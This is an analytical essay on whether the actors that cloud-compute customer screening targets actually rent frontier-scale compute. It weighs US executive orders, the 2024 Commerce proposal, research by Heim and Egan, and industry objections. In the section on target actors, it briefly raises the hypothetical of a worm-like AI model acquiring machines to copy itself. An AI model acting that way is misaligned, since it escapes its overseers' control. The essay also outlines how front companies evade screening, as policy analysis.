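# Whether the Actors That AI Compute Oversight Targets Rent Frontier-Scale Cloud Compute

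## What the question is and how much compute is at stake

Compute oversight is a set of proposals to govern artificial intelligence (AI) through the computing power, or compute, that developers use to train and run AI models. Training one of the most capable models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running for months, and many developers rent those chips from cloud companies. If governments required cloud companies to identify their largest customers and to report or refuse some of them, officials might learn of a dangerous training run before it finished.

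All of this assumes that the actors worth worrying about rent compute. Advocates of the idea think that enough of them do. Sceptics answer that rival states own their machines, that governments already know the well-funded laboratories, and that criminals and terrorists have no use for a frontier training run. The dispute is partly about who rents what from whom and partly about size, because a customer who needs 30 chips deals with the cloud industry differently from one who needs 30,000.

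The scale of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Frontier-scale compute is enough to train a model near the most capable of its time, and that amount rises every year.

### How developers rent compute

A compute provider is a company that rents out computing power in its data centres. Some are very large, such as Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, while others specialise in AI chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that developers use these providers because the hardware is expensive up front and a large operator can run it more cheaply than a small one.

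On-demand accounts are at the small end of cloud rental. The customer signs up on a website, picks a type of machine and pays by the hour. The machine may be virtual, meaning a slice of a server shared with other customers, or a whole physical server, known as bare metal. Providers usually collect little identifying information. When the US Commerce Department asked in 2021 what providers collect at sign-up, respondents said there was no uniform set of data, but that an email address and a payment method were normal. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs US export controls, reports these answers.

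Frontier developers instead reserve clusters through negotiated contracts for a stated number of chips over a stated term. They want thousands of chips with fast connections between them, preferably on one site. Such clusters are scarce, so developers have to ask well ahead. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, observe that orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually pass through a sales team. The provider may already run something like an identity check at that stage, if only to make sure it gets paid.

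A reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it on. The provider's contract is then with the reseller, and the provider may know nothing about the person using the compute.

The largest customers rent whole data centres, in one of two ways. Some rent the chips along with the building and power, which means they are renting compute. Others install their own chips in a leased hall, so they own their compute and rent only the space, electricity and cooling. The proposed US rule covers products that give a customer "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources", which includes bare-metal servers. On a plain reading, it doesn't cover a hall leased without chips, no matter how many the tenant installs.

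Many of the best-known developers don't fit neatly into any of these descriptions. Heim and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft, Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google, and Meta, which mainly supplies its own compute. They would also count a company's internal supply as compute provision, so that no company could avoid a rule by calling its use internal. This stretches the ordinary meaning of "customer", and it shows how much frontier work already took place outside the arm's-length rental market in 2024.

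### Customer screening and its origin in banking

Customer screening means establishing who a customer is and who owns it, and refusing, licensing or reporting the customer where rules require. Banks call this know-your-customer, or KYC, and the name and method in the cloud proposals come from banking.

The banking version had a slow start. The US Bank Secrecy Act led to a requirement that banks report transactions above $10,000 in a day, but regulators did not enforce the Act's reporting requirements from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty. Evasion rose too, as customers began to split their transactions across days and accounts to stay under the limit, which bankers call structuring. Egan and Heim tell this history partly as a warning, since a customer could also try to split a training run into pieces.

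Banks' current identity checks date from after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when Congress required banks to run a customer identification programme. *Department of Commerce Seeks Comment on Proposed CIP Requirement* (2024), by the law firm Mayer Brown, lists the duties. Before opening an account, a bank must obtain the customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number. It must verify them, for example against a passport or a company's articles of incorporation, and check the customer against lists of known or suspected terrorists. Since 2016 it has also had to identify a corporate customer's beneficial owners, the people who actually own or control the company. It must keep the file for five years after the account closes. The legal standard is modest, requiring only that the bank be able to form a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is.

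The cloud rule proposed in 2024 follows this pattern closely. A provider would collect a foreign customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses it logs in from. It would also identify every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who holds at least 25 percent of the customer or exercises substantial control over it. The rule uses the same "reasonable belief" standard, and the provider would keep its records for two years.

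The analogy is imperfect because compute providers see less of the relevant activity than banks do. A bank can track the movement of money, but confidentiality terms and sometimes encryption keep a compute provider from seeing what a customer does with the chip-hours it bills for. Heim and colleagues argue that billing records and basic technical data would probably still let a provider tell a large training run from other heavy use. They call for further work to make such methods robust against customers who try to disguise a run.

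### The target actors, and what became of the rules

The main texts differ in the actors they cover. Egan and Heim worry first about adversarial militaries, particularly organisations linked to China's People's Liberation Army, and about companies on the Entity List, a US register of foreign organisations that may receive listed American goods only under licence. They add "non-state actors of concern", but say little about who these are, and malicious actors whom a future model might help to develop a biological weapon. A footnote adds AI systems themselves. A model that behaved like a computer worm might try to obtain more machines to copy itself, and requiring every customer to be a real legal entity would make this harder. Egan and Heim's scheme would also let the US government identify which companies are working at the frontier, whether or not they are hostile to anyone.

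President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) dealt with developers and owners of compute separately from renters. Companies had to tell the government about any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired or possessed a computing cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second had to report it and its location. The part on renting was aimed, by its own account, at foreign malicious cyber actors. It directed the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their machines to train a large model with potential for malicious cyber activity. The order therefore didn't rely on rental records alone, but it relied on owners to report their own clusters, which reaches few owners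 other than law-abiding companies under US jurisdiction.

The Commerce Department's proposal followed in January 2024. It also drew on an older order, number 13984, which President Trump had signed in January 2021 and which concerned hackers' use of cloud servers. The rule would have worked in two layers:

- Providers would verify the identity of every foreign customer, however small the account. If the customer and all its beneficial owners were American, the rule did not apply.
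- Providers would report to the Commerce Department, within 15 days, any transaction with a foreign person that they knew, or had reason to know, could result in the training of a large model of the kind described in the 2023 order.

Foreign resellers would have had to run the same identity checks, and the American provider would have been responsible for their compliance. The law firm DWT noted that the government could not have enforced the requirements directly against a reseller, so the likely penalty was termination of the reseller's contract. The Commerce Department could also have prohibited or restricted accounts for a named foreign person or for everyone from a foreign jurisdiction.

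The Bureau of Industry and Security gave stronger reasons for the rule on ordinary servers than on AI training. It reported that foreign hackers "have utilized" American cloud services to steal data, spy and target critical infrastructure, and that they move quickly to fresh accounts afterwards. For AI training, it offered only a forecast that these actors "could use" large rented clusters to train models that assist their attacks.

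Neither text is in force. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025), a letter to the Speaker of the House, confirms that Executive Order 14148 revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. The revocation removed the legal basis for the training reports and the reseller checks, though the 2021 order separately authorises the basic identity checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, but its copy of the text dates from March 2025, so the status may have changed since. The US government has meanwhile turned to export controls. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a rule in effect from 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that provide significant compute to companies headquartered in China,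 among other countries.

### Five conditions for catching anyone

Screening can catch a target actor only if the actor needs the compute, rents it, rents it from a covered provider, can be identified, and is hindered by the response. A hypothetical customer, Corvane Labs, illustrates why all five conditions are necessary. It is a front company for a foreign military research institute that wants a model requiring 10^26 FLOP to train.

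Suppose first that the institute's engineers can get what they want from an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. They fine-tune it (train it a little further) on a few dozen chips. Corvane never places an order close to frontier scale, so a scheme that screens for such orders would not detect Corvane.

Or the institute does need the full 10^26 but has a data centre of its own. Corvane opens no account anywhere.

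Corvane may rent from a non-American company that does not operate in the United States and is in a country without a screening law. That company has no duty to ask who is behind the order.

Suppose Corvane now signs with a covered provider in Virginia. Its papers are in order, its director is a real person, and its declared investors live in a friendly country. The provider forms a reasonable but false belief about who Corvane is.

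In the last version, the provider realizes the papers are misleading. If the law requires only a report, and no official acts on it within 90 days, the run finishes. If the provider refuses the order, Corvane may sign with another provider the following week. Moving to another source of compute in this way is called displacement, and when it is easy, identifying the customer correctly achieves very little.

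In each version four conditions could be perfectly satisfied and the institute would still get its model. The chance of catching a given actor is a product:

P(caught) = P(needs it) × P(rents it) × P(covered provider) × P(identified) × P(hindered)

Each factor is the probability that its condition holds, given that the earlier ones do. If every factor were 80 percent, the product would be about 33 percent; if every factor were 90 percent, it would be about 59 percent. These percentages are also invented, but the factors do multiply, so if any one of them is zero, the product is zero.

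Lawmakers can extend a rule to more providers and back up reporting with licences or refusals. They have much less control over whether an actor needs frontier-scale compute or prefers to own it. Sceptics focus most of their criticism on these first two conditions.

### How many chips, and how much money

The H100, a chip made by Nvidia, is the usual yardstick for compute. It performs at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. In real training a chip spends much of its time waiting for data or for other chips, so a common working assumption is that it delivers 40 percent of that. An hour of one H100 then yields

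989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 1.42 × 10^18 FLOP.

Dividing 10^26 by this figure gives about 70 million chip-hours. A 90-day run has 2,160 hours, so the job needs about 32,500 chips. The number of chips scales in proportion to the size of the job.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | H100s for a 90-day run | Cost at $2 per chip-hour | Cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | 70,000 | 33 | $140,000 | $280,000 |
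| 10^24 | 700,000 | 325 | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3,250 | $14 million | $28 million |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4) | 14 million | 6,500 | $28 million | $56 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 32,500 | $140 million | $280 million |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 351 million | 162,500 | $700 million | $1.4 billion |

The two hourly prices are assumed round numbers. Actual rates depend on the chip, the length of the contract and the state of the market, and each extra dollar per chip-hour adds about $70 million to the cost of a 10^26 run. The table also counts only the final training run. Egan and Heim note that trial runs and refinements can bring a project's total to two to four times the final run's compute, so a developer who ends with a 10^26 model may have rented 200 million chip-hours or more.

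GPT-4, OpenAI's March 2023 model, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by common estimates. Egan and Heim cite a training cost of $50 million, which falls within the table's range, though the agreement is partly luck because OpenAI used an older chip. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI. This was the largest figure Epoch had published as of September 2025. Developers seldom disclose these numbers, but the leading models of 2026 have probably gone higher, so it is safer to treat 5 × 10^26 as a minimum for the present frontier.

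Which developers a rule covers depends on where in this table it sets its threshold. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the level of GPT-4, a fifth of the 10^26 operations in Biden's order. They also expected training compute to keep doubling every six to twelve months. At that pace, compute at the frontier grows fivefold in 14 to 28 months. A fixed threshold that covers a handful of developers in one year will cover many more a few years later.

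The order's provisional test for cloud reports counted a foreign customer's model only if it took more than 10^26 operations to train and was trained on a cluster with a theoretical speed of at least 10^20 operations a second. A cluster needs about 101,000 H100s to reach that speed at 16-bit precision. A customer using the 32,500 chips in the table would have passed 10^26 operations in 90 days without meeting the speed condition. The provisional test would therefore not have covered that run, though the Commerce Department was free to revise the conditions.

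At the bottom of the scale, a run of 10^23 FLOP occupies 33 chips for three months and costs about as much as a few expensive cars. A customer can rent that much without a sales team or a reserved cluster on the scale that Egan and Heim describe. The 2023 order set a threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological sequences, but it applied to what developers had to report about themselves. The order's provisional test for cloud providers had no lower threshold for biological models, so a foreign customer who rented those 33 chips to train one would have left a name and address on file but triggered no training report.

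## The case that screening reaches the right actors

Advocates of customer screening never claimed that it would catch a customer with 33 chips. Egan and Heim concede that their scheme would miss some harmful models. They point to specialised models that already existed in 2023, needed little compute, and either raised concerns about chemical and biological weapons or helped hackers choose targets. For the weapons concern, they cite Fabio Urbina and colleagues (2022) on the misuse of drug-discovery software. They think a threshold low enough to cover such models would mean collecting too much information to be useful and would burden the whole industry. They would leave these risks to other tools, such as intelligence work on known suspects and cooperation between governments and companies against hackers.

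Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, recommend leaving small-scale computing alone, partly to protect privacy. They expect this gap in oversight to widen as chips get cheaper and training methods get more efficient, until unsupervised compute is enough to train models that now require a large cluster. They recommend using the large, supervised clusters to build defences against cyberattacks and biological threats before dangerous capabilities become widely accessible. A list of cloud customers does little to help build those defences.

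The remaining customers are those who want large training runs. Advocates make four separate arguments for screening them, only some of which depend on hostile actors renting compute today. The three main texts are policy proposals with little data on who rents. Lennart Heim and Janet Egan co-wrote all three, so the texts are not fully independent of one another.

### Most developers pass through a provider

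The simplest argument is that few organisations can afford to buy and run enough hardware to train a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010, while the computing power a dollar buys has doubled only every two to two and a half years. Over two years, a developer who kept pace would have needed 16 times the compute and at least eight times the budget. The first groups to reproduce GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, either had abundant compute themselves or received large grants from organisations that did.

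Sastry and colleagues write that most AI development takes place on rented chips, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental market outside China. A rule for a few cloud companies would therefore reach most people who train large models before the models exist. The timing matters because a finished model is a file that its owner can share or a thief can copy, and running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.

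Cost also affects which hostile actors are likely to rent. Renting the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run costs roughly $140 million to $280 million at the prices assumed earlier, while Sastry and colleagues put the cost of building a large data centre at up to several billion dollars. An actor with a few hundred million dollars, or one in a hurry, has good reason to rent, much more than a government that can spend billions and wait several years.

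This argument holds only if all five conditions are met, and its evidence mainly supports the second, that developers rent, and only for developers in general. Suppose that 95 of 100 large developers rent compute and that the only three hostile ones are among the five that own theirs. A rule covering renters would then apply to 95 percent of the industry and miss all three hostile developers. Sastry and colleagues give no percentage for their claim about rented chips. They also observe that most major developers either belong to one of the three big cloud companies or have a partnership with one, and governments have little need for a customer list to find those developers.

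### Banning the sale of a chip that the same buyer can rent

In October 2022 the United States barred sales of the most advanced AI chips to Chinese organisations. Egan and Heim object that these organisations could still use the chips over a network, without any formal oversight. The sales ban was meant to keep a rival's military from benefiting from advanced AI. A developer can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns, so the reason for banning sales is also a reason to oversee rental.

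Some supporters of controls on remote access concluded that Congress should ban rental too. A bill that Representative Jeff Jackson introduced in July 2023 would have prohibited support for remote use of controlled chips by actors in China or Macau, and the later Remote Access Security Act targets the same gap. Egan and Heim oppose a blanket ban. They expect that American cloud and chip companies would lose market share as Chinese customers turned to domestic hardware or to providers elsewhere. They would instead require a licence when a company on the Entity List wants compute above the threshold, and use the screening records to learn whether broader restrictions are needed.

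The argument takes its first condition from existing policy, since officials who ban chip sales have already decided that the buyers' access to compute matters. Its second condition is a prediction that customers who cannot buy chips will rent them. Banning sales while allowing rentals would be inconsistent even if no Chinese company had ever rented a chip. But the gap would then do no harm, and the argument, though valid, would be unimportant. If companies do use the gap, a licence rule stops them only if the remaining three conditions hold: the rule covers the provider, the provider can detect front companies, and the customer cannot get comparable compute elsewhere.

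### A provider can meter rented chips and switch them off

Egan and Heim treat rental as equivalent to sale but do not support a ban on it. They resolve this tension by looking at what happens after the deal. The US government cannot recall an exported chip or control its use, and a buyer can combine many small purchases into one large cluster. A renter has computing power only while the provider supplies it, and the provider already counts chip-hours for billing.

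Egan and Heim suggest warnings when a customer reaches, say, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold. The provider would have to complete its identity checks by the time the customer reached the threshold, or end the customer's access. Their proposed GPT-4-level threshold would leave a fair amount of time for these checks. A customer running 32,500 H100s uses 780,000 chip-hours a day. In a 90-day run, it would trigger the first warning on day 9 and the second on day 14, and would cross the threshold on day 18. The provider would usually know sooner, from the contract.

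Heim and colleagues rate cutting off an account as highly feasible, and providers do it routinely. But providers cannot yet identify a dangerous model among a customer's workloads without looking at the customer's code or data. Under Biden's 2023 order and the proposed rule, the government could make a provider restrict foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but it had no explicit authority to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might be misused later. The provider also has to cut off the account before the training run finishes, because it can't recall a model the customer has already downloaded.

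The contrast with sold chips depends on current hardware. Sastry and colleagues describe chips that would stop working, or slow down, unless a regulator periodically renewed a digital licence stored on them. This would let a regulator disable a chip even after it was sold, though they call such mechanisms highly speculative and warn that attackers might hijack them.

The argument compares two ways of supplying compute, so it can hold even if no hostile actor rents today. An official deciding whether to let a doubtful company buy 10,000 chips or only rent them has reason to prefer rental, whatever the company has done so far. The argument mainly supports the fifth condition, that the response hinders the customer. Stopping a particular hostile project still requires the other four, including that the project agrees to rent, and an actor that expects to be cut off has a reason to own its chips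 instead.

### Early warning, and a second source on known laboratories

Before the 2023 order, according to Sastry and colleagues, the US government typically learned of an advanced model when its developer announced it. Satellite images and company publications can show where large data centres are and who owns them, but they show much less about who is using them. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough power for a large training run. Only a minority of these contained AI chips, and nobody knew exactly how many.

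Customer records would help fill this gap. Egan and Heim would have providers look for signs such as funding of unclear origin and a request for much more compute than the leading models of the day have used. They expect few borderline cases, since most customers either stay far below the threshold or go well past it. If they are right, the list of customers to examine would be short enough for officials to investigate individual companies.

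It is hard to say how often such a list would include an unexpected organisation. Sastry and colleagues themselves think public information usually gives a rough idea of which organisations have a lot of compute. The case for early warning therefore depends on a fairly unusual kind of developer, one with tens of millions of dollars to spend on chips but no public profile.

Heim and colleagues put more weight on checking the developers that governments already know. Most information about frontier training comes from developers, who have growing incentives to obscure it, and laws that require them to report on themselves don't remove those incentives. A cloud provider has its own records. If a developer says it used a cluster to train several small models, none large enough to report, the provider can compare this account with the chip-hours it billed and the traffic between machines, and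 refer a mismatch to a regulator.

Some experimental evidence supports this. Heim and colleagues cite classifiers, trained on a public dataset of more than 3,000 computing jobs, that told ten AI model architectures apart with 95 percent accuracy. They caution that the researchers who built the dataset mostly generated the data by running the jobs themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups, and that nobody was trying to disguise anything. Even a 5 percent error rate could be too high if each error means reporting an innocent customer to the government.

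A provider's reports are also unreliable when it has a stake in the developer. Heim and colleagues warn of "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" where the two are the same company or close partners, and propose outside scrutiny and protection for whistleblowers. Several of the best-known laboratories have such ties to their providers, so provider reporting is least reliable for some of the developers it would be most useful to check.

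Screening can provide early warning and independent evidence even when the customer isn't hostile. The customer only has to need a lot of compute, rent it from a covered provider and give its real identity, and most legitimate developers that rent would meet those conditions. The fifth condition is also easier to meet, because an official can learn something from a report without stopping anyone. This argument therefore holds even if no hostile actor rents compute today, but it would then justify supervising the AI industry rather than catching adversaries.

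### Whether screening keeps hostile customers away

Supporters of screening can argue that it deters hostile customers, although Egan and Heim do not make this claim themselves. If providers screened every large order for two years and found no hostile customers, a sceptic would conclude that there were none to find, but a supporter could answer that the screening had kept them away. The sceptic's best evidence could therefore also be a sign that screening works.

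The mechanism is plausible. A front company that applies to a screened provider risks losing its money and several months of work, and exposes the people behind it. It will apply only if

(1 − p) × V > p × L,

where p is the chance that screening exposes it, V is the advantage of this provider over its next-best source of compute, and L is what exposure would cost it. If p is 30 percent, a loss a little over twice V is enough to keep the company away. Screening doesn't have to be especially accurate to deter.

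But V depends on the alternatives. Screening drives hostile customers away from a provider most easily when they have a good alternative, which is also when it does least to stop them. For example, if an unscreened provider in another country offers nearly the same chips at nearly the same price, V is close to zero, and even a weak check will send the front company there. The screened provider then sees no hostile customers, but the hostile project still gets its compute.

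This also makes the claim hard to test. An empty list could mean that no hostile actor wanted to rent, that some wanted to and gave up, that they rented elsewhere, or that they got through undetected. Telling these apart requires evidence from outside the screened providers, such as the order books of unscreened ones or intelligence about abandoned projects. Comparing countries that adopt screening at different times might help in principle, since a rise in orders from obscure new companies in the unscreened country would suggest displacement. But orders of this size are few, and total demand for compute is growing so fast that a handful of customers moving across a border would be hard to detect.

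Screening can also change people's behaviour without making them give up, as when bank customers split up their transactions to stay below reporting thresholds. There is less evidence from AI, because the 2024 proposal never came into force and the new licence rule for data centres has not yet started. Sanctions law and providers' own credit checks may have discouraged some hostile customers, but any absence of such customers so far can't be evidence that mandatory screening for AI training works.

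### What the authors added in 2024

In 2023, Egan and Heim called for international cooperation, but thought that American dominance of the cloud market would make even a purely domestic scheme globally significant. Five months later, Heim and colleagues were more worried about displacement. Their 2024 paper says the scheme's success depends on adoption by many countries, and predicts that if one country acts alone, malicious actors and high-risk projects will move to places with less scrutiny. It also suggests looking at some runs below the threshold to detect customers who split a project among providers. Its own proposal covers only frontier-scale compute, and it does not defend the Commerce Department's plan to identify every foreign cloud customer.

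Heim and colleagues consider allowing exports of advanced chips only to countries that adopt similar oversight, which would reduce the number of unscreened alternatives. That would raise V in the inequality above, since a front company would have fewer unscreened providers to rent from, and a customer that screening turned away would be more likely to lose its compute. The plan works only while the United States and its partners lead in making the chips, and Heim and colleagues acknowledge that it could hurt the American chip industry on which that lead depends.

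## The case that screening misses the actors it is meant for

The sceptics' strongest argument assumes that every actor worth catching is a rival state, a well-funded laboratory, or a non-state group such as a criminal gang or terrorist organisation. Rival states own their clusters, so they are never among a cloud company's customers. Governments already know the well-funded laboratories. Criminals and terrorists have no use for a frontier training run, and what they do want to run needs only a few dozen chips. On this argument, a cloud company's customer list would not reveal any dangerous actors.

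This version of the argument combines points from several sources, and much of the material comes from advocates of screening. Sastry and colleagues concede that public information usually shows roughly which organisations have a lot of compute, and Egan and Heim concede that some harmful models need very little. The claim about states rests on cost, since a rich and patient government has less reason to rent than a company does. The organisations that opposed the 2024 US proposal instead assumed that hostile states do rent American servers, and doubted that an identity check would stop them.

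A state that owns its chips does not meet the renting condition, and a terrorist group that needs 33 chips does not meet the frontier-scale condition. A known laboratory may meet all five conditions, in which case screening would catch it. The claim about laboratories is therefore that screening adds little to what the government already knows. This claim is weaker than it looks, because officials can know that a company has 100,000 chips without knowing what it is training on them.

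The argument by elimination also works only if each claim holds without exception. Suppose, hypothetically, that 20 actors are worth catching and each claim is true of 90 percent of the actors it describes. Two would still be among the renters, and two undetected frontier projects might well justify questioning a short list of large customers. A sceptic can weaken the claim from "nobody" to "hardly anybody", but whether screening is worthwhile then depends on how much it costs.

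Some actors don't fit the categories. Corvane Labs, the hypothetical front company, belongs to a state but rents compute the way a start-up would. US rules may forbid a commercial company in China to buy the chips it wants, even if it is well known and independent of the military. In the mid-2020s such companies could apparently rent time on those chips in neighbouring countries, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

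Egan and Heim left open the option of extending screening to companies that use their own chips. This would help with an American company that trains in-house, but the operator of a data centre in a rival state has no reason to comply.

The claim about criminals and terrorists depends on what a small amount of compute can do. Sara Hooker (2024) argues in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between training compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because small recent models often outperform much larger old ones. If she is right, dangerous groups may never place a large order for compute. That supports the sceptics' view of screening, but those groups would still be dangerous. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend thresholds as a low-effort first filter for choosing which models deserve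 a closer look. Their defence works for the largest models, but small ones would have to be covered by other tools.

### What opponents of the 2024 rule said about deterrence

Most published criticism concerns identification. Several opponents of the Commerce Department's proposal relied on *Addressing the Abuse of Domestic Infrastructure by Foreign Malicious Actors* (2023), a report by the National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee (NSTAC), a panel of industry executives who advise the US president. The committee studied how foreign hackers misuse American servers and concluded that identity checks on foreign customers "would be unlikely to decrease" the abuse.

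That finding rests on the mixed opinions of the officials, companies and financial institutions the committee heard from. Some officials expected identity checks to improve threat monitoring, while another admitted having no data on whether the checks would be useful. The committee reported that nobody had briefed it on a rigorous study of the trade-offs, and it could not obtain data to compare cloud accounts with bank accounts. The White House had also asked it to preserve "a voluntary, private sector-driven operational model", so it was unlikely to recommend mandatory checks.

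The reasoning behind this case is stronger than the data. Some of the committee's briefers pointed out that the hackers who most worry investigators work for states and are the best able to pass for Americans. They can get a US internet address, phone number and postal address, or break into someone else's account.

Five organisations made similar points to the Commerce Department in 2024. *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS*, from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, lists ways to deceive a provider of infrastructure as a service (IaaS), or rented computing. A hostile customer can use stolen payment details, hide behind shell companies, or buy a verified account on the black market. ITIF's main example is Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group that used valid accounts and kept its access to some victims'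 networks for at least five years. The case shows that state hackers can stay hidden inside a network they have broken into, but it provides little evidence about whether they could pass a cloud company's checks as a new customer.

Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, called the checks "unlikely to be an effective deterrent" because they depend on hackers telling the truth about themselves. The figures he cited from the security company CrowdStrike again measure speed after a break-in: intruders took 62 minutes on average, and two minutes at the fastest, to move beyond the first machine they had compromised.

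The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), a trade body, predicted that hackers would easily evade screening by using false identities, hiding behind third parties, or moving to providers outside the United States. It gave no data on how often any of this happens.

The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents hosting and cloud companies, found "zero substantial evidence" that the rule would improve security. The complaint is fair, because the government had had three years to collect evidence. But the coalition then treats the advisory committee's finding as conclusive, although the committee also lacked data. The lack of evidence is a reason to test the rule and doesn't show that it would fail.

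The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* (2024) raises the problem of straw customers, Americans who open an account for somebody else. The institute, a non-profit think tank, thought the proposed customer checks would be "a mere inconvenience to sophisticated state actors". It preferred another option in the proposed rule, which would exempt providers that run an approved programme against abuse. Kelly and Saade developed this idea for the institute in *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products*, which proposes managing risk over the whole life of an account. In their view, checks at enrolment would cost a lot and reduce risk only a little.

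The Chamber, SIIA and the coalition all represent cloud companies that would have paid for the checks. The two think tanks have a less direct interest, but Kelly and Saade drew on a year of working-group discussions with providers. Cloud companies also know more than anyone else about fraud on their own servers, so their interest is no reason to dismiss the trade groups' claims. But none of the three groups supported its claim about deterrence with members' records, such as the share of abusive accounts opened under false names.

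### Cheap accounts and negotiated clusters

Nearly all of this criticism is about hacking. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Trust & Safety in Cloud Services*, hackers usually send their traffic through rented virtual servers so that it appears to come from inside the United States, then abandon the accounts before anyone can investigate. Hackers can also buy stolen logins on a criminal market, often for accounts whose owners have stopped using them.

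A frontier-scale cluster of 32,500 H100s costs $65,000 an hour to rent at $2 per chip-hour, or nearly $1.6 million a day. A stolen credit card won't cover that, and the owner of a hijacked account would soon notice the bill. The customer also needs the cluster for months, so it can't use it briefly and disappear.

| Objection to identity checks | Against a hacker's cheap account | Against a negotiated cluster of 32,500 H100s |
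|---|---|---|
| Customers use stolen cards or hijacked accounts | Strong | Very weak, because of the price |
| Customers vanish before anyone investigates | Strong | Weak, because the run takes months |
| Providers have too many customers to check | Strong | Weak, because such contracts are few |
| Providers can't see what customers are doing | Strong | Partly true: they see chip-hours, but usually not the model |
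| Customers use shell companies or straw buyers | Strong | Strong, though a convincing front costs more |
| Resellers conceal the real user | Strong | Strong |
| Customers move to a foreign provider | Strong | Depends on whether a large enough cluster is free |

The cost objection has little force for the largest contracts. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition cites a survey in which banks spent $500 to $4,500 on each customer review, while the Commerce Department estimated $39. The difference could ruin a company that rents out servers for a few dollars a month, but $4,500 is about 0.003 percent of a $140 million contract. SIIA applied the 5.2 percent of revenue that banks spent on compliance to American cloud revenue of $48.6 billion, and estimated a total cost to the industry of $2.5 billion a year. That estimate assumes cloud companies would check customers on the scale that banks do,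 which a scheme for frontier-scale rentals would not require.

Delay is a more serious problem. In the same survey, bank reviews took 31 to 210 days. Some of the checking could happen during contract negotiations, but a 210-day review would take more than twice as long as a 90-day training run.

The hacking analogy still holds for the smallest runs. The 33 chips needed for a run of 10^23 FLOP cost about $1,600 a day to rent. Someone using a false name, or with access to a large company's account, might be able to rent them for some time.

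Providers can normally see the size of a large order, even if they cannot see what the customer runs. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says that providers cannot monitor customers' workloads and would have to take a customer's word about whether it was training a large model. But *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, by Heim and Egan, points to billing records, and SIIA agrees that providers normally see the amount of compute and the type of hardware.

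Voci proposed a reporting test based on those two facts. If the government insisted on AI reports, he would have limited them to customers from countries of concern who used, for example, 10^26 FLOP on export-controlled chips within three months. So even an opponent of the rule thought providers could report frontier-scale use. But his test would be easy to avoid. A customer with 25,000 H100s would take about four months to pass 10^26 FLOP and would use only 7.7 × 10^25 in any 90 days. ITIF warned that hostile customers would operate just below any threshold, and they could stay below this one and still train the full model by taking longer.

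The objection to screening that holds up best is that actors can hide behind shell companies. A state can give a front company a real office, real directors and enough money to pay every invoice. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition says providers rarely ask who owns a corporate customer and that this information is often not public. Even a provider that asks about every owner with at least 25 percent could miss five nominees who hold 20 percent each, unless it discovered who controlled them.

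The coalition's proposals would make this easier. It wanted to exempt mass-market products from identity checks. For larger customers, a provider could treat anyone who signed up from an American internet address as American, and would then not have to ask who owned them. Corvane Labs could pass that test with a proxy server, one of the evasion methods the rule's critics describe.

Moving to a provider abroad is harder for a frontier developer than for a hacker, who can use almost any web host in the world. Interconnected's *ai is turning clouds into banks*, a commentator's blog post, counts only a handful of clouds that matter for AI, compared with more than 4,000 American banks. It excludes Chinese clouds because US regulators can't reach them, but those clouds are the obvious alternative for a Chinese customer.

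The US rule of November 2026 addresses large rentals much more directly than the 2024 proposal did. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), it applies to data centres anywhere in the world that provide a company from China, or from certain other countries, with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule also covers access through intermediaries and calls for chip exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks who owns its customers. These provisions answer much of the criticism about resellers and foreign providers, although a well-prepared front company could still get around them.

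### Three different reasons to doubt screening

A sceptic of screening may think that its targets don't rent, that they rent but providers can't identify them, or that they rent and the United States is better off letting them. People often treat these claims as one, although they require different evidence and lead to different policies.

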